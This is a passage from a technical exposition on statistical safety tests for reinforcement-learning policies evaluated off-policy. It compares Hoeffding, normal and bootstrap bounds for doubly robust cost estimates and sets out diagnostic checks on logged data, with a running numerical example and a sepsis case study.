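Jiang and Li give the two-sided version, with $\ln(2/\delta)$, and note that it applies directly to DR because DR averages independent runs. In the running example, possible scores range from −0.808, for a harmless fast run, to 8.192, for a harmful one, so $b$ is 9.

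| Logged runs | Hoeffding margin | Normal margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.10 | 0.232 |
| 1,000 | 0.348 | 0.073 |
| 10,000 | 0.110 | 0.023 |

With the Hoeffding margin added, even a DR estimate of zero exceeds the limit of 0.20 until the log has about 3,000 runs. The margin is wide because it depends on the largest possible importance ratio, however rarely that ratio occurs. For five decisions in a row, per-step importance sampling has a range of about 66,000, so with 1,000 logged runs the margin is over 2,500, even though a run can cost at most 5.

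Jiang and Li consider strict bounds too pessimistic in practice and use bounds based on the normal distribution. *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning* (2024) supports this choice with experiments on lower bounds for reward. The tests allowed some failures, but bounds from Hoeffding's inequality and the related Bernstein inequality never failed and were sometimes too loose to fit on the plot. A bound based on Student's $t$, which is almost the same as the normal bound when the log is large, was much tighter and failed at about the permitted rate.

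### Why upper bounds on cost fail more often

Those experiments computed a lower bound on reward, but a safety test uses an upper bound on cost, and rare harms with large ratios affect the two bounds differently. In the running example, 4.8% of logs of 100 runs contain no harm after a fast decision. If such a log has ten fast runs, DR estimates the cost at about 0.002. The standard error also falls from 0.14 to 0.027, because the missing harms would have supplied most of the spread between scores. The 95% upper bound is then 0.047, so the policy passes.

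The normal approximation hides this problem because it treats the estimate and its standard error as unrelated. Counting the possible logs directly shows that the rule falsely accepts the policy about 5% of the time at 100 logs and 0.1% at 1,000. The 5% rate matches the target only because the policy is well over the limit. At 100 logs, the upper bound is below the true cost of 0.272 about 17% of the time, so the rule would wrongly accept the policy about that often if the limit were 0.27. At 1,000 logs, the upper bound is still too low about 7% of the time. A lower bound computed from the same scores at 100 logs is above the true cost only about 1% of the time.

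*Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) notes that importance-weighted returns often have heavy upper tails, which makes intervals hard to estimate. If the log misses the tail, the estimate is too low. Underestimating reward makes the operator too cautious about the new policy, but underestimating cost makes a dangerous policy look safe. Hanna and colleagues similarly note that most importance weights are close to zero and pull the estimate towards zero. They therefore rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, which makes zero the worst possible outcome for reward, whereas for cost it is the best.

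An analyst could copy their approach by estimating the probability of no harm and subtracting it from 1. If the importance weights in the log then average less than 1, the shortfall counts as harm. If a log of 100 runs has seven fast runs, all harmless, and 93 slow runs, two of them harmful, ordinary importance sampling gives a cost of 0.002 and this method gives 0.269. With ten harmless fast runs, the expected number, there is no shortfall and both methods give 0.002.

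With few actions and a single decision, an exact binomial bound works better. After ten harmless fast runs, the 95% upper bound on the probability of harm from going fast is 0.26. The target policy's cost could then be 0.233 or higher, so the operator would reject it. If harm from going slow is fixed at 0.02, the policy can pass only after 13 fast runs, all harmless. This bound does not extend easily to long runs, where almost every sequence of states and actions occurs only once.

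### Safe policy improvement

Operators often have to choose among several candidate policies. Jiang and Li tested DR on this problem in Mountain Car, with reward in place of cost. They trained policies on 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the data and mixed each with the behaviour policy in ten different proportions, which gave 40 candidates. They then used the remaining data to estimate each candidate's value and the standard error of that estimate. Each candidate's score was its estimate minus $C$ standard errors. They picked the candidate with the highest score, but kept the behaviour policy if no candidate scored above that policy's value.

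DR led to much larger improvements than importance sampling, whose estimates were too noisy to justify accepting policies very different from the behaviour policy. Both methods did best with $C=0$, or no margin, because nearly all the trained policies were good. This could hide unsafe choices, so Jiang and Li repeated the experiment with policies trained to minimise the reward. In this second experiment, a smaller $C$ made both methods less safe. At the same $C$, DR was as safe as importance sampling, and possibly safer at 5,000 runs.

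The two experiments show that average performance on good candidates is a poor guide to how large the margin should be. An operator does not know in advance how many candidates are bad.

A search over 40 candidates also needs a larger margin, because each violating policy has its own chance of passing. Dividing $\delta$ by 40 keeps the overall chance of a false acceptance to 5% but raises the normal margin at 1,000 logs from 0.073 to 0.135. The larger margin depends on the extreme tail of the distribution, where the normal approximation is least reliable.

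*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) similarly divides $\delta$ among several objectives, such as reaching a goal and staying out of pits. This is stricter than necessary for one policy fixed in advance, because a policy that violates a limit passes only if the bound for that limit is wrong, and the probability of that is at most $\delta$ even without the division. The division matters when the operator tests several policies or wants all the bounds to hold at once.

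Satija and colleagues used DR with a Student's $t$ margin on 100 random 10 × 10 grids, with between 10 and 2,000 logged runs and $\delta=0.1$. They counted a failure when the new policy did worse than the behaviour policy on either objective. The failure rate stayed below 10% at every log size, whereas a method that optimised a weighted sum of the objectives often failed regardless of how much data it had. A safe fallback makes low failure rates easier to achieve, and the improvement over the behaviour policy was smaller with less data.

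*Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (2024) compared selecting policies by point estimates of risk with selecting them by upper bounds on risk, using four candidates per dataset. In small samples, selecting by point estimates sometimes led to a policy worse than the one that produced the log. Selecting by the paper's own upper bound never did, and it led to the best candidate more often than selecting by the looser bounds.

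Some algorithms return to the test data after a failure, which gives violating policies more chances to pass. For example, the method in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) trains a policy on one part of the log and tests it on another. If the policy fails, the method pulls the next one more strongly towards the behaviour policy. Chittepu and colleagues reduce the need for repeated tests by using a wider margin during training than in the final test, so that the first candidate is more likely to pass.

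### Bootstrapping with models

Hanna and colleagues replace the normal margin with a bootstrap. They draw $n$ runs with replacement from the $n$ logged runs, estimate the policy's value on this resample, and repeat this 2,000 times. For a 95% lower bound on reward, they sort the results and take the value at the 5% point. An upper bound on cost would use the 95% point. They apply this to two estimators. The model-based estimator fits a new dynamics model to every resample and simulates the target policy in it. The weighted doubly robust (WDR) estimator uses a single model fitted to the whole log to save computation.

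Hanna and colleagues tested both methods in Mountain Car and CliffWorld, where an agent moves around cliffs to a goal and receives a large penalty for falling. CliffWorld has linear dynamics with random noise. One set of models could represent these dynamics exactly, while the other was misspecified because it used squares and cubes of the state variables but no linear terms. They ran the Mountain Car test 400 times and the CliffWorld test 100 times at each log size, and compared the bounds with true values from a million simulated runs.

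Both methods generally gave tighter bounds from less data than bootstrapped importance sampling did. Failure rates were roughly the permitted 5%, and well below it in Mountain Car for most log sizes. With only two logged runs, every method could fail more than 5% of the time. A bootstrap assumes that the log resembles the full range of possible outcomes. If the log contains no harmful fast runs, for example, no resample will contain one. Hanna and colleagues call bootstrap bounds "semi-safe" because this assumption leaves them without a guarantee for finite logs.

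In CliffWorld, the misspecified model happened to underestimate the policy's value, so its lower bound was safe but converged to a number that was too low. Hanna and colleagues warn that a model with the opposite bias, like the one in the running example, would make the method unsafe, but their experiments did not include such a case. The misspecified model also meant that the WDR bootstrap needed a larger log before it beat weighted importance sampling, which uses no model.

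In principle, an operator could widen the bound by the limit on model bias that Hanna and colleagues derived for dynamics models. The constants in that limit are larger than necessary. Its derivation uses Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total variation distance between real and simulated runs by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The inequality holds with a factor half as large as theirs, and non-negative costs allow another halving. The tighter limit on the bias is

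$$H\,c_{\max}\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}},$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the divergence for whole runs under the target policy.

In the running example, $D_{\text{KL}}$ is 0.138. The tighter limit on the bias is 0.263, and the original limit is 1.05, which is more than the highest possible cost. The actual bias is 0.18. But the operator cannot compute the divergence, because it depends on the true harm probabilities. Hanna and colleagues suggest using cross-entropy, a standard prediction loss that can be measured on the log and is never smaller than the divergence when outcomes are discrete. But cross-entropy also includes the randomness of harm itself, so even a perfect model would get a margin of 0.53 in the example, and no policy could pass.

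The WDR bootstrap avoids lasting model bias, but WDR is still biased in small logs. Hanna and colleagues describe this bias as a pull towards the behaviour policy's value, though this is strictly true only of weighted importance sampling. They consider it harmless when testing whether the new policy beats the behaviour policy, because the pull will not move the estimate past the behaviour policy's value. With a fixed cost limit, however, the pull can cause a false acceptance if the behaviour policy's cost is well under the limit, as in the running example.

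They recommend the WDR bootstrap when the model's quality is unknown, and concentration inequalities, such as Hoeffding's, when safety requires a strict guarantee. If nobody recorded the behaviour policy's probabilities, the model-based bootstrap may be the only option, but the operator then also lacks the importance ratios needed to test the model properly.

### Checks on the log

A margin can't make up for relevant evidence missing from the log, so an evaluator should also examine what the estimate depends on. The table shows several checks on three possible logs of 100 runs from the running example. The first two logs each have ten fast runs, and two harms among the slow runs. The third has no fast runs and two harms.

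| | Three harmful fast runs | No harmful fast runs | No fast runs at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR estimate | 0.272 | 0.002 | 0.092 |
| 95% normal upper bound | 0.506 | 0.047 | 0.095 |
| DR minus model, in standard errors | +1.3 | −3.3 | 0 |
| Effective sample size | 12 | 12 | 100 |
| Average importance ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Harmful fast runs | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The third log is very unlikely when the behaviour policy goes fast 10% of the time, but a similar log would be normal if it went fast once in 1,000 runs.

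The gap between the DR estimate and the model's estimate measures the model's average error on the target policy's actions. If the gap is large compared with its standard error, the operator has good reason to distrust the model. In the running example, a one-sided 5% test of the gap detects that the model is wrong in about a quarter of logs with 100 runs and in nearly all logs with 1,000. A small gap with a large standard error is not evidence that the model is right. In the second log, the gap is −3.3 standard errors, which is significant but wrongly suggests that the model overestimates cost. In the third log, the gap is zero because the log has no data that could contradict the model.

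Errors in different situations can also cancel in the overall gap. Suppose the log records whether the road is icy, and the model predicts a 0.30 probability of harm for every fast run, but the true probability is 0.10 on dry roads and 0.50 on ice. If a policy goes fast equally often on both, the average gap is zero and the cost estimate is correct, but the same model underestimates the cost of a policy that goes fast mainly on ice. An evaluator can detect these errors by computing the importance-weighted average of observed minus predicted cost separately for each region of states and actions.

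Hanna and colleagues similarly recommend weighting the model's held-out errors by the importance ratios. But the regions must be defined by recorded variables, so checking by region would not reveal the problem if the ice was missing from the log. The check also requires enough data in every region. Testing 20 regions at the 5% level produces one false alarm on average, even if the model is perfect.

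Effective sample size shows whether a few runs dominate the estimate. With 100 logged runs it is about 12, so the nominal sample size is misleading. Effective sample size is calculated from the ratios alone, so it is the same for the first two logs and cannot show whether harms are missing from the data. In the third log all the ratios are equal, so it is 100, the maximum, even though the log contains no data on going fast.

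The average importance ratio should be close to 1, so checking it exposes that case. The check can also detect incorrect behaviour probabilities. With the earlier mistaken probability of 0.15 for going fast, the average ratio at 1,000 logs is more than five standard errors below 1. But the check misses the error in the earlier example of unrecorded ice, where probabilities estimated from the log give an average ratio of exactly 1.

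Agreement between estimators that use the same ratios is weak evidence that their estimates are accurate. Satija and colleagues evaluated treatment policies for sepsis on records from 20,954 intensive-care patients, scoring survival as 100 and death as −100. The clinicians' policy scored 64.8. A policy trained only to maximise survival scored 97.7 with DR and 97.6 with WDR, and the results varied little across ten random splits of the data. Yet this policy recommended vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, in 562 of the 722 patient states where clinicians usually gave none. Satija and colleagues caution that such estimates are only a proxy for real performance. They also set a separate objective that penalises treatments seen fewer than ten times in the training data, which limits how far a policy can shift towards treatments with too little data to support its estimate.

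The last check is to count the harmful events that determine the estimate. With 1,000 logs in the running example, the estimate depends almost entirely on the 30 harmful fast runs. With 100 logs it depends on about three, and changing one of them from harmful to harmless lowers the estimate by 0.09, enough to bring an average estimate under the limit. If the count is zero, the operator should use an exact bound or collect more data, whatever the normal margin is. The count cannot include harms that nobody recorded or that a supervisor prevented. It also gives no information about actions the behaviour policy never took, for which the operator needs a pessimistic bound or a controlled trial.
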